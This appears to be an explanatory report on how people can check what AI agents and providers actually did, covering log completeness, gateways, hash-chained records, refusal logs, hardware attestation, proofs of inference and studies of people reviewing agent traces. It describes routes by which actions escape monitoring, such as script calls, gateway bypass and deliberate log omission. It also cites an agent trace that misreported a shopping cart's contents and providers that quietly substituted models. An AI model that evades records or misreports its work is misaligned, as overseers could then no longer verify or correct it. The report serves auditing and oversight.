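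*Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (Han, 2026) uses similar verdicts to find out which rule a team of AI agents broke. Han considers every history that fits the records. A violation is "supported" if all of them contain it, "ruled out" if none does, and "unknown" otherwise. Han proves that removing records can make a settled verdict unknown but can never reverse it. If the bank's history went missing, the woman would lose her evidence for the agent's claim without gaining any evidence against it. This holds only if she knows the history is missing. If someone deleted one login and still presented the history as complete, she could reach the wrong verdict.

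### An agent without the means

The woman doesn't need a complete record of the agent's actions if she can show that it had no way to log in. Evidence that it never had her password or any other credential for the bank would strongly support that.

Settings are normally weak evidence of what an agent did because, as Zhao points out, they can show only what it could do. But showing that an agent could not do something is enough to show that it did not. For example, settings that reliably prevented the agent from opening the bank's website would support the claim that it never did so. If the settings allowed it to open the site, they can't settle whether it did.

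However, an agent may not need the password. If it works in her browser, she may already be logged in to the bank there. Her agent can also use her mailbox, so it might be able to request a password reset and open the link the bank sends. She would need to know that the bank requires something else, such as a code sent to her phone. She would also need evidence that the settings did not change during the fifteen minutes.

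### One gateway for every action

A *gateway* is a program that sits between the agent and the outside world and records what passes through it. If the agent can reach the internet only through a gateway, and the gateway's log for those fifteen minutes lists only her mail company and the gym, she has good evidence that the agent did not contact the bank. Zhao recommends checking this log and the agent's own log against each other, as Dai and colleagues did with their ledger.

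The gateway's log can show what the agent did not do only if the agent has no route around the gateway. Traffic over a second network connection, or a web page opened by the provider's servers on the agent's behalf, would not appear in the log.

An agent can also act through the gateway without each action getting its own log entry. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) gave an agent a tool that could run a script containing many operations. The agent took about 86% of its 1,283 actions this way. For each script, the gateway recorded only one call and the script's text. A reader who searched such a log for entries labeled "bank" could miss a visit that a script had made.

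It also matters who runs the gateway. If the provider does, it could leave a visit out of the gateway's log as easily as out of the harness's, and the two-histories argument applies again. A gateway on the woman's home router, or one run by another company, would keep a separate log that the provider does not write.

### The bank's own history

The bank's own records are the best source for a claim about the bank. If its login history is complete and contains no login between 10:00 and 10:15, then neither the agent nor anyone else logged in during that time. The woman doesn't need to know how the agent works or which routes it could have taken.

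A shared account is a problem only if the history contains a login. The woman can avoid the problem by staying out of her account while the agent works. Otherwise she needs the bank to record which device or program logged in. The same problem arises with the fourth email in Zhao's example, which only the mail gateway recorded. Either the agent or a person using the same account may have sent it, so the verdict stays undecidable until another record identifies the sender.

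A login history can also miss a visit. If she logged in at 9:50 and left the page open, the agent could read her balance at 10:07 without a new login. A full access log, which lists each page the bank's server delivered, would include that visit, but a customer may be able to see only her logins.

If the bank has lost its records for that morning, the claim is undecidable. In another of Zhao's examples, a company loses an hour of approval records while moving its data. Zhao counts this as a failure of record-keeping, not as proof that an email went out without approval.

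Someone also has to search the whole history. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) sets out rules for certifying that an agent never did something it was obliged to do. A negative result for one page covers only that page, so the software must have a negative result for every page it received, as well as a deadline by which the agent should have acted. Even a complete search can't show that the pages captured every way the agent might have acted. The deadline matters for promises such as "I'll check on Friday whether the gym has replied," because a missing entry is no sign of a broken promise until Friday is over.

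### Numbered entries

If a log numbers its entries, deleting one leaves a gap. Suppose the agent's visit to the bank was entry 3 of 5 and someone deleted that entry. The remaining entries would be numbered 1, 2, 4 and 5.

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) presents a design based on this idea for groups of agents that may belong to different companies. Independent recorders observe model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, changes to stored memory, and task handoffs between agents. Each recorder numbers the entries for each channel separately, links them in a hash chain, and keeps publishing the latest root in a public log. If someone deleted entry 3 and renumbered the rest, the record would no longer match the published roots. The design could also raise an alarm as soon as entry 4 arrived without entry 3.

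*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) applies a similar method to batches of events. It puts a fixed number of events into each Merkle tree and links the roots of successive trees, so a missing batch breaks the sequence.

Numbering the entries in a log can reveal that a numbered entry is missing. An action that never reached the recorder gets no number, so it leaves no gap. Deleting the newest entries also leaves no gap, at least until another entry arrives, so a log should end with a closing entry that gives the total. A gap also doesn't show what is missing or why. The missing entry might record a visit to the bank or a second search of the mailbox, and a crash might have caused the gap.

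Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the channels with a recorder. Before the agents start work, the company that deploys them has to sign and publish a list of the channels it will record and those it knows it won't. An investigator can then tell a record that has gone missing from one that nobody planned to keep. This requirement is sensible even for much simpler products. So far, though, they have only proposed an architecture, not built a system, and they don't know whether companies could afford to run it.

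### Saving the record before acting

Logs often lose entries when a computer crashes. One remedy is to let an action run only after the system has saved a record of it. A missing record is then evidence that the action did not run.

In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested this on Oathpost, a program that decides whether an agent's tool calls may go ahead. Oathpost saves each decision in a hash chain before it answers. If it can't save the decision, it returns an error, and software that "fails closed" then refuses to run the call.

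Shaw disrupted the system in 13 ways, such as killing the database, cutting the network and filling the disk. In 70 runs, including some without a disruption, the test program sent 155,946 requests and received 125,112 decisions. It kept its own list of these decisions, and each one was in the chain exactly once. In a further test of 17,810 calls, no call that was set to fail closed ran without a saved permission.

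A comparison showed why the order matters. Shaw set the database to confirm each entry slightly before it was safely on disk, then killed the database in each of five runs. Seven decisions that clients had already received disappeared from the database. Every hash chain still passed its checks, because only its newest entries were missing.

The safeguard takes time. At low load, saving the record took up about 45% of the server's time for each decision. Each save locked the customer's chain for about 13 milliseconds, during which no other entry could be added. One customer could get a median of 58.5 decisions a second before more than 1% of answers took over half a second. That rate could limit a company with hundreds of busy agents. The delay would hardly matter for one person's agent. At the median response time of 28 milliseconds, the 59 actions in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's median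 coding session would take less than two seconds in total. These timings all come from one laptop, and the delay would be much longer with a distant database.

The chain lists decisions, not completed actions. In the main test, 287 requests had a decision in the chain but received no answer, and another 4,548 answers arrived after Oathpost's client software had stopped waiting, which it does after two seconds. An entry reading "allowed: open Harbor Bank" would not therefore prove that the agent opened it. This is the safer kind of error for claims of absence, because the chain contains too many entries rather than too few.

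Two other limits matter more to the woman. By default, Oathpost lets a call run without a decision and notes the gap, so a missing decision is evidence that no call ran only if someone has set the agent to block such calls ("fail closed"). Shaw also assumed that every call goes through Oathpost and that its operator is honest. Saving first protects the record against crashes, but it doesn't stop a provider from deliberately leaving out a visit.

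### Proving that an item is not on a list

An ordinary Merkle tree can efficiently prove that a log contains an entry. But *F-PKI* (2021), a proposal for website certificates, explains that a tree with its entries in order of time cannot efficiently prove that an entry is absent. The entry could have been anywhere in the log, so the reader would need the whole log to rule it out.

Sorting the list solves this. Suppose a gateway keeps an alphabetical list of the websites the agent visited, and gym.example is directly followed by mail.example. If the agent had visited harborbank.example, that name would be between them. The woman needs inclusion proofs for the two neighbors and evidence that they are next to each other. *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (2017) describes a neater version in which each leaf of the tree covers an interval. One leaf would record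 that gym.example is on the list and that nothing follows it until mail.example, so she would need only an inclusion proof for that leaf.

The woman still has to trust that the tree's builder sorted it correctly, because a dishonest one could put harborbank.example at the end. *F-PKI* describes an alternative called a *sparse Merkle tree*, which has a place for every possible hash (2²⁵⁶ for SHA-256). The hash of a website's name determines the website's place in the tree, and the proof shows that this place is empty. The full tree is too large to store, but nearly all of it is empty and has predictable values, so software can work with only the occupied parts.

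Sorting could also fix a weakness in Figuera's public log, which can withhold some of an owner's receipts. According to *Dynamic Merkle B-tree with Efficient Proofs* (2020), a proof of absence is equivalent to a proof that covers a whole range. If the log sorted receipts by owner label, it could prove that it had returned every receipt under a given label.

These proofs show only whether a name is on the list. If the gateway never recorded the AI's visit to the bank, the proof that harborbank.example is not on its list would still be valid, even though the AI had visited the site. The method is most useful when an independent party already keeps a complete list and wants to answer one question about it without revealing the rest. Even then, a proof that uses the two neighboring entries reveals their names.

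### Estimating what every log missed

When several incomplete logs cover the same work, their overlap can be used to estimate how much is missing from all of them. Biologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch have marks.

Suppose one log of an agent's work has 40 entries, another has 50, and 20 actions appear in both. The second log caught 20 of the 40 actions in the first, or half of them. If it also caught half of all actions, its 50 entries imply a total of 100:

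total = 40 × 50 / 20 = 100

Together the logs contain 40 + 50 − 20 = 70 different actions, so about 30 are in neither.

The calculation assumes that the logs miss actions independently of each other. Suppose there were 100 actions, but a network failure hid the same 30 from both logs. The logs' 40 and 50 entries would all come from the other 70 actions, and about 29 actions would probably appear in both. The estimate would be 40 × 50 / 29, or about 69, and no one could detect the error from the result.

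In November 2026, Theodoro published a test of the method on agents' logs. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions in a test system while killing and restarting the programs that forwarded two of the system's logs, so that records really went missing. One log came from the software that sent the calls and the other from the software that received them. A third record showed the state of the system at the end, including the messages it had sent. A separate program kept the true count, which was between 316 and 353 actions per run in the main test. On average, about 7% of these actions were in none of the three records.

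The estimate combined the two logs into one list and compared it with the end-state record. Its 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, and its median error was about four actions. An estimate from the two logs alone was on average 54 actions too low, and its interval contained the true count in only 10 of those runs. The logs had lost many of the same actions in the same outages, as in the network failure above.

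Theodoro planned 300 runs and excluded 23, mostly because of timing problems in the test system. If the excluded runs count as failures, the result is 269 of 300, too few to show the method meets the study's 90% target.

The method requires six conditions. Theodoro measured how often the interval contained the true count when each of five of these conditions did not hold. These tests used simulated losses, except the one for the end-state record.

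| Condition | Result without it |
|---|---|
| No trustworthy counter already numbers every action | Not applicable: if there is one, its last number is the total |
| Software can match the records of one action exactly, for example by a shared ID | 89% in one setting and 40% in another |
| At least two logs list every action separately, including actions inside scripts, and do not lose a whole script's entries at once | 76% when no log listed the actions inside scripts |
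| One record is of a different kind, such as the end state | 10 of 277 runs, or 4% |
| Actions missing from both logs are as likely as others to appear in the end-state record | 19% |
| The interval is wide enough to allow for the loss of many entries in a row | 56% |

Nobody can check these conditions by looking at the estimate. They have to examine how the system produces and transmits its logs.

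Capture-recapture can't settle the claim about the bank. It estimates how many actions are missing, not which ones, and an error of four actions is far too large for ruling out a single login. It is also unsuited to deliberate concealment, because an agent that hid its bank visits from every log would violate the condition about what the end-state record shows. The estimate is useful for judging a log that someone presents as complete. If about 30 of 100 actions are missing, the lack of a bank visit among the other 70 is weak evidence that none occurred.

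### Records of refusals

Sometimes an agent tries to do something and other software blocks it. The agent could then truthfully say "I did not open your bank account", but the user would probably want to know that it tried. Zhang's PunkGo does not record blocked actions.

*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) proposes that every action its software controls should end in a record, even if the action never ran. The record marks the action as executed, partly executed, pending or not executed. If the software blocked the agent's visit to the bank, the log would contain the attempt with a "non-execution proof". The software also calculates the share of expected steps that have receipts. An action with three of four expected receipts scores 0.75, so a reader can tell a complete record from a partial one. An action that bypassed the software would have no score.

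Other proposals cover requests that an AI declined. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026), an Internet-Draft last updated in October, was prompted by an incident in January 2026. By Kamimura's account, xAI's Grok generated millions of harmful images while the company claimed that its moderation was working, and outsiders had no way to check the claim.

Under the draft, the system writes an ATTEMPT record when a request arrives, before it checks whether the request is safe. It later adds exactly one outcome: DENY if it refused, GENERATE if it produced the content, or ERROR if something failed. The records contain a hash of the request and not its text. An auditor can then check that the numbers agree:

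attempts = refusals + generations + errors

Suppose a provider logs 1,000 attempts, of which 960 led to generations, 30 to refusals and 5 to errors. The other five have no logged outcome, and the auditor can ask what happened to them. They may still be in progress, or the provider may have failed to log the results.

The provider could delete an attempt together with its outcome, and the numbers of attempts and outcomes would still match. Kamimura notes that detecting this requires a separate commitment to the full set of records, such as a public log. The draft offers no way to find out if the provider never wrote an ATTEMPT record. The records can therefore provide evidence that an AI refused a particular request, but not that it refused every harmful one. Kamimura knew of no implementation outside the organization that publishes the draft.

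*Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026) uses tests instead. The operator of a system that controls agents attacks a fresh, isolated copy of the system and publishes a signed report. For each attack, the report includes the system's error message, the complete log of the attempt, and a list of the event types that would have appeared in the log if the attack had succeeded. A reader checks that the log contains none of these events. A value that changes with each run prevents the operator from presenting an old log as a new test.

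If the operator published a failed defense as well, the report would still be valid and useful to readers. But the operator runs the tests and signs the results, and the report doesn't prove which version of the software was tested. It also doesn't cover the time between tests, so a test attack blocked on Monday is only indirect evidence of what the system did with the woman's bank account on Tuesday.

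### Wording an honest negative

A statement that something did not happen should specify the actions, the period and the channels it covers, and it should name the records behind it and who wrote them. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) describes records that do part of this by listing both the claims they support and the claims they do not. For the gym case, a product could adapt its wording to the evidence:

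| Evidence | Wording |
|---|---|
| Only the harness's log | "Our log has no visit to Harbor Bank between 10:00 and 10:15. We wrote the log ourselves, so it cannot rule out a visit." |
| The log of a gateway run by another company | "The gateway recorded no connection from the agent to Harbor Bank between 10:00 and 10:15. It does not cover connections that bypass it." |
| The bank's complete login history | "Harbor Bank recorded no login to your account between 10:00 and 10:15. An account page that was already open would not appear in this record." |
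| A login history with that morning missing | "We cannot tell whether anyone logged in to your account, because Harbor Bank's records for this period are missing." |
| A record of a blocked attempt | "The agent tried to open Harbor Bank's website at 10:07, and the gateway blocked it." |

If the agent searched the mailbox, the statement should add that it may have seen bank statements there. The statement does not cover what the provider's staff or systems later did with the conversation. Showing that requires evidence from the provider's own computers.

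Ordinary software should choose the sentence by fixed rules, because a language model writing it freely may overstate what the records show. Han gave models identical records with different instructions. With a general prompt, the models' answers were often more certain than the records justified. Models largely avoided this when the prompt specified which records could settle the question and when the answer had to be "unknown".

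## How to check what the provider's own computers did with a conversation

The woman in the gym membership case may want to know whether the provider stored her conversation, whether an employee read it, whether the company trained a later model on it, and whether the advertised model wrote the answers. She can't find out from her bank, even with its complete login history, or from her mail company or the gym, because none of them can observe what happens on the provider's computers.

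In attestation, hardware signs a statement about the software a computer is running. This can support claims about storage and access. A separate kind of cryptographic proof can show which model produced an answer.

### Attestation in Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on iPhones, iPads and Macs, handles many requests on the device and sends harder ones to servers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* introduced these servers in 2024 with the promise that nobody except the user could access the data sent to them. The phone checks a server in five steps:

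1. Apple publishes each version of the server software and adds its hash to a public transparency log, a list that can only grow.
2. When a server starts, its security hardware computes a hash of the software it has loaded. Engineers call this hash a *measurement*.
3. The hardware signs the measurement and an encryption key for that server. The signing key stays inside the chip, where the server's software can't copy it.
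4. Before the phone sends a request, it checks the signature and looks for the measurement in the log.
5. If it finds a match, it encrypts the request so that only that server can read it, and sends it. Otherwise it sends nothing and shows an alert.

If someone at Apple adds a line to the server software that copies every request to a disk, the software's measurement changes. Phones won't send anything to the new version unless Apple lists it in the log, where outside researchers can find the extra line. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's description of this arrangement as "an enforceable guarantee".

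An alert can have causes other than a mismatch. Apple tells users to check first for a service outage and mentions an attack on the system as a very rare possibility.

If the listed software doesn't keep requests or let anyone read them, the check supports the claims that staff can't read a past conversation and that Apple can't train on it, because the conversation no longer exists. Apple may still record the approximate size of a request and its response, the features used and the time taken, without linking them to an account. If the user has agreed to share Device Analytics, Apple may also collect aggregated trends about the content it processes.

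### Who inspects the software and who makes the chips

The phone checks only that a version is on the list. People have to read that version to find out whether it protects the user, and the phone can use it before they finish. Apple gives researchers a security guide and a way to run the server software on their own computers. According to AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe*, Apple pays up to $1 million to anyone who can run code of their choice on the system with any privileges they want. Apple (2025) has also published a report on its controls over server setup for the year to July 2025, but the report covers the company's procedures more than the contents of each version.

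The user also has to trust the hardware, since a chip that signed a false measurement would make every later check unreliable. Apple designs the chips in its own servers, so the same company writes the software and makes the hardware that measures it, and no second party records what ran.

That partly changed in 2026, when Apple began running some requests on Google Cloud, with Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that any component that could leak user data must have attestation from at least two independent vendors. Under that requirement, a dishonest or hacked chip maker could no longer forge a measurement alone. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware it uses, and promises to publish all the software. It planned to phase in the protections during a summer preview, so the earliest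 requests may not have had all of them.

Anyone with physical access to a server may be able to get around the chip's protections. Researchers have published physical attacks on both the Intel technology that Apple now uses and its AMD equivalent. Apple writes that it does not rely on these technologies alone.

### Flaws that a valid attestation did not reveal

WhatsApp's Private Processing is a well-documented example of how attestation can go wrong. It runs AI features such as message summaries on Meta's servers, inside *trusted execution environments*, which are areas that the hardware isolates from the rest of the computer and from its owner. The security company Trail of Bits audited the system before launch and found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026).

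In one case, the server loaded a settings file after the hardware had taken its measurement. An insider at Meta could have used that file to load spying software, and the attestation would still have been valid. Meta now restricts what the settings can contain.

The attestation also contained nothing specific to the phone's connection, so an attacker who broke into one server once could have copied its attestation and keys to a fake server and used them indefinitely. Meta now ties each attestation to a random number from the phone. Trail of Bits also found that the system did not check the attestation of the graphics chips that run the language models.

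By launch, Meta had fully fixed 16 of the issues and partly fixed four. It left the other eight, which were minor, and explained why. Trail of Bits expects other companies' systems to have similar flaws, so "attested" is best read as meaning only that the server runs listed software, which may still be unsafe. Outsiders also still had trouble rebuilding an identical copy of WhatsApp's server software, which makes it harder to establish which software a given measurement represents.

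### The Apple Intelligence Report

Apple gives users a record of what their own device sent. The user opens Privacy & Security in the settings, taps Apple Intelligence Report, and chooses a report covering the last 15 minutes or seven days. She can then export it as a file called Apple_Intelligence_Report.json, according to the Apple instructions quoted in Daring Fireball's *How to Generate a Report of Apple Intelligence Requests* (2025).

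The report lists requests that the device sent to Private Cloud Compute, including those that began on an Apple Watch. It also lists requests to other companies' AI services if the user has turned on those extensions. The file is in JSON, a text format for software, so the user can open it in a text editor, but it isn't laid out for easy reading. Anyone who wants a record of more than a week has to keep exporting the report.

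In early 2025, many users found their Apple Intelligence report empty. heise's *Data protection report for Apple Intelligence is still rare* cites a survey by the Apple news site 9to5Mac in which only 15% of respondents had seen any content. On a device at heise's offices, the exported file was 59 bytes long and had two empty lists, "modelRequests" and "privateCloudComputeRequests". heise could not determine whether the requests had stayed on the device or the report had a bug.

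An empty report has several possible explanations:

- The device handled every request itself, which is the most private outcome.
- The user switched the report on, or changed its duration, after the requests.
- She had temporarily disabled Face ID or Touch ID, in which case Apple warns that recent requests may be missing.
- The report failed to record a request.

She can narrow these down by sending a test request that should appear in the report. John Gruber of Daring Fireball did roughly this in March 2025. His seven-day report was empty, and it stayed empty after he used Proofread on a 4,000-word article. When he used Summarize on the same text, a long entry appeared. This made a fault a less likely explanation for the empty reports, since the report could evidently record a request. The same test works on any device, although Apple may since have changed which features use the cloud.

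The report covers only Apple Intelligence. If the woman used a separate chatbot app on her iPhone to cancel the gym membership, she could learn nothing about that conversation from an empty report.

### WhatsApp and Google

Meta and Google have built similar systems, but a user can check less of Google's than of the other two.

| | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | WhatsApp's Private Processing | Google's Private AI Compute, as of November 2025 |
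|---|---|---|---|
| Check before sending | The device looks for the server's measurement in a public log | The device looks for the server's measurement in a public log | Google's systems check the server and give it a key, and the device checks for that key |
| Who keeps the log | Apple | Cloudflare | Google |
| What the user can see | An exportable list of requests | An exportable report with messages, answers and attestations | Entries in a Pixel phone's network log |

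Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes the most detailed report of the three. It contains the type and time of each request, the messages sent, the answer, the server's attestation, and a signature from Cloudflare, the internet company that keeps the log. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) notes that this log covers server software and hashes of the prompts given to the language model. A researcher could use these items to check months later which software had handled a request, without relying on Meta's word.

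The signatures cover the server's software but not the messages. WhatsApp's own app fills in the message text from whatever is still on the phone, so it redacts deleted messages and leaves out locked chats. The reports are off by default, so someone who starts to worry after a conversation may have no report of it.

Some information leaves the protected servers. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* covers a feature that runs whole AI conversations on Private Processing. Suppose the woman asks there how to get out of a gym contract. The model may search the web by sending an unencrypted query of up to 100 characters to Meta's ordinary computers, which forward it to a search company. Meta does not attach her identity, but the query could contain revealing details. She can see its exact wording in the chat and in the report, and she can switch web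 search off.

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes servers that run its Gemini models for features on Pixel phones. Google published hashes of the software in a ledger and let auditors examine the software itself. It planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later release. Until it does, outsiders have to trust that Google's servers run the software listed in the ledger.

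NCC Group, a security company, examined Google's Private AI Compute between April and September 2025. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that NCC Group found three issues in the attestation mechanism and a way to identify users, in some conditions, from the timing of traffic through the relay that hides their network addresses. Google rated the timing problem as low risk because the traffic of many users mixes together. NCC Group (2025) noted that it had only partly examined some components, including the relay.

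### Which model wrote the answer

A provider can save money by answering with a smaller model than the one it advertises, or with a *quantized* copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. This, or something like it, does happen. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Answers from 11 of the services did not statistically match those of the models Meta had released.

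Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presents a prototype called FlashProve that can expose such a switch. The provider first publishes a *commitment* to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Like a hash, the commitment fixes the weights without revealing them. For each request, the provider's computer produces a proof that the committed model generates this output from this input. The user's software can check the proof without having the weights or running the model. The proof is *zero-knowledge*, meaning it reveals nothing about the weights.

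Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a similar system for models whose weights are already public. The two give an idea of current costs:

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Speed on one graphics chip | About 110 tokens (pieces of words) a second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Computing time compared with running the model | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
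| Size of one proof | About 19 MB | About 141 MB |
| Time to check it | About 17 seconds | About 19 seconds |

At Sable's speed, a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to prepare each model, and that preparation then covers about 16 million requests, according to Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

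These figures are a large improvement on an older system, zkLLM, which *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured at 388 seconds for a model with only 7 billion parameters. But a company that proved every answer would still need dozens of times its present computing power, so proofs make more sense for a few important answers or for random checks.

The two systems also prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the one the model rates most likely to come next. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but less strictly, and would not reveal that a provider had cut the reply short. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including where it ends. But it isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights.

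Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding can vary from one computer to another. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A provider would have to serve this altered version to its customers, or the proof would be for a model they weren't using.

### Cheaper checks

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, proposes leaving the normal model in place and proving only randomly chosen parts of its work. If a share σ of the work is wrong and the software checks k random parts, the chance of catching at least one wrong part is:

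1 − (1 − σ)^k

Ten checks catch bad work 99.9% of the time if half the work is wrong, but only 40% of the time if 5% is wrong. Song uses 315 checks because a dishonest provider could keep trying until the selected checks missed the bad work. The default setting guarantees detection only if at least half of the work or half of the tokens break the rules, so a provider could replace 49% of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering the threshold to 10% would take 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times the computing. The method is also still slow, taking 450 seconds to produce one proof for a model with just 0.6 billion parameters.

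Other methods take much less computation but give the checker access to some or all of the weights. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves compact hashes of the model's intermediate values, and a checker with the same model can compare them with its own. The lighter method in *Towards Verifiable AI* takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a run and about 12 milliseconds to check a proof, but each proof reveals some of the weights. Neither method suits customers of a company that keeps its weights secret.

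Outsiders can also test a service by sending it many questions. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a statistical test that can detect when a service answers 10% of requests with another model. The test takes a few hundred requests, costs cents in fees, and needs a few minutes on a graphics chip to score the answers. It met the researchers' criterion for false alarms on all 26 honest services in their normal configuration. It is probably the most practical option for a consumer group or a journalist. It can show that a service substitutes models, but not whether it did so for one particular answer.

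### A correct computation with a false answer

A proof of inference shows that a particular model produced a particular text from a particular input, but not that the text is true. The proof would be just as valid if the model had invented the gym's cancellation policy.

The same applies to an agent's report. If the harness returned a false confirmation to the model that the email had been sent, a proof would confirm only that the model then wrote "I sent the cancellation". Song explicitly says that the method does not protect against false tool results.

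A proof that the right model generated the answer also doesn't show what else happened to the conversation. The provider could produce a valid proof and still save a copy of the text for its staff.

### Staff, training and the police

None of these techniques can show that nobody at the provider read an ordinary chat. ChatGPT and Claude store conversations so that users can reopen them. Even if the servers that ran the model had perfect attestation, an employee with access to the stored copy could open it without changing any measurement. The company could also train on that copy. The setting that turns training off records the user's request but doesn't show whether the company complied.

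Reports to the police are even harder to check, because an employee can make one by phone or email. The police would have their own record, but the user usually can't see it and may not know which police force to ask.

Providers publish general policies instead. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that it sends conversations to human reviewers when it detects that a user is planning to harm others. The reviewers may refer a case to the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI said it was not referring cases of self-harm at the time. In 2025, Google warned in its privacy notice for Gemini that human reviewers read some chats, and that it could keep those chats for up to three years even if the user deleted her activity. OpenAI also publishes counts of government requests for user data.

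The woman can learn from such policies that a reviewer looking for threats is unlikely to be interested in a chat about a gym membership. She can't tell from a count of government requests whether any of them concerned her.

A provider could do better on staff access by showing each user who had opened her conversations and when. OpenAI kept an internal log of this information for ChatGPT agent. Outside witnesses could expose later deletions from such a log, but they couldn't expose access by a route that the log didn't cover.

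## Whether people can find errors in a record of an AI's actions

A complete, signed record is little help to someone who reads it and misses the mistake. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how often people miss mistakes. The researchers, from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, ran three 12-person studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files.

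The studies included only 28 people, eight of whom took part in two of the studies. All 28 worked for a large technology firm and had some experience with agents, so most consumers would probably do worse.

### A log with three items and a cart with two

Magentic-UI gives the user a *trace* that lists the agent's plan, describes each action and the reason for it, and summarizes groups of actions. The user can also watch the browser live or page through screenshots alongside the text. The agent writes much of the text, so the trace combines a log of actions with the agent's own account of them.

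In the first study, each participant ran three tasks at once and could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

| Task | Finished attempts | Ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant in the cart | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family of four would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

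The one failed pizza order is the clearest case of a misleading record. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The participant read in the log that the cart held three items and believed it, but the cart in the browser held two.

The aquarium figure counts wrong results, not overlooked errors. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the right answer. Another saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed that assumption, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching.

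People also disagreed about what counts as an error. One participant saw that the agent had found five of the six tuna recipes and considered that good enough.

### Three ways to summarize a trace

Many participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers tried out three kinds of summary:

- **Flowchart:** boxes and arrows that show the agent's main steps in order.
- **Citation:** a short written explanation of the answer, with underlined phrases that open the relevant screenshots.
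- **Specification:** a checklist of what a correct answer must satisfy, plus a list of the assumptions the agent made.

Twelve people, including eight from the first study, reviewed tasks that the agent had already finished. They always had access to the full trace, and they judged whether each answer was right, wrong or impossible to confirm. The researchers accepted "impossible to confirm" as a correct verdict for some tasks.

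| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so some of these differences may come from the tasks. But the participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A process can look reasonable even when one of its steps is wrong. For example, a flowchart of the gym cancellation would look just as orderly if the email gave the wrong month.

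On average, participants liked the specification best and the full trace least. But when eight of them ranked the four displays by how well each supported checking, the full trace came first because of its detail.

### An interface designed for checking

For the last study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking an icon next to a requirement highlighted the text or screenshots behind it.

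Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half of the tasks had wrong answers. Participants had about five minutes per task and could use the web freely.

| Measure | Standard trace | New interface | Effect size (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time per verdict | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
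| Time per verdict when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.56 |
| Confidence when they missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The effect size is *Hedges' g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual results, with a small correction for sample size. For the time taken to catch an error, the spread was 61.7 seconds and the correction 0.97:

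g = (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 × 0.97 = −0.65

By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, in either direction.

Participants gave 48 verdicts with each interface, of which 35 were correct with the standard trace and 37 with the new one. The new interface helped them catch errors sooner, but the averages in the paper imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The two extra correct verdicts were on right answers, which participants rejected twice with the standard trace and never with the new interface.

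With so few people, all of these estimates are rough. The 95% interval for the time saved on caught errors runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so there may have been no saving. The interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the effect could be anything from a moderate harm to a large benefit. The interval for the rise in confidence among people who missed an error runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which barely excludes zero.

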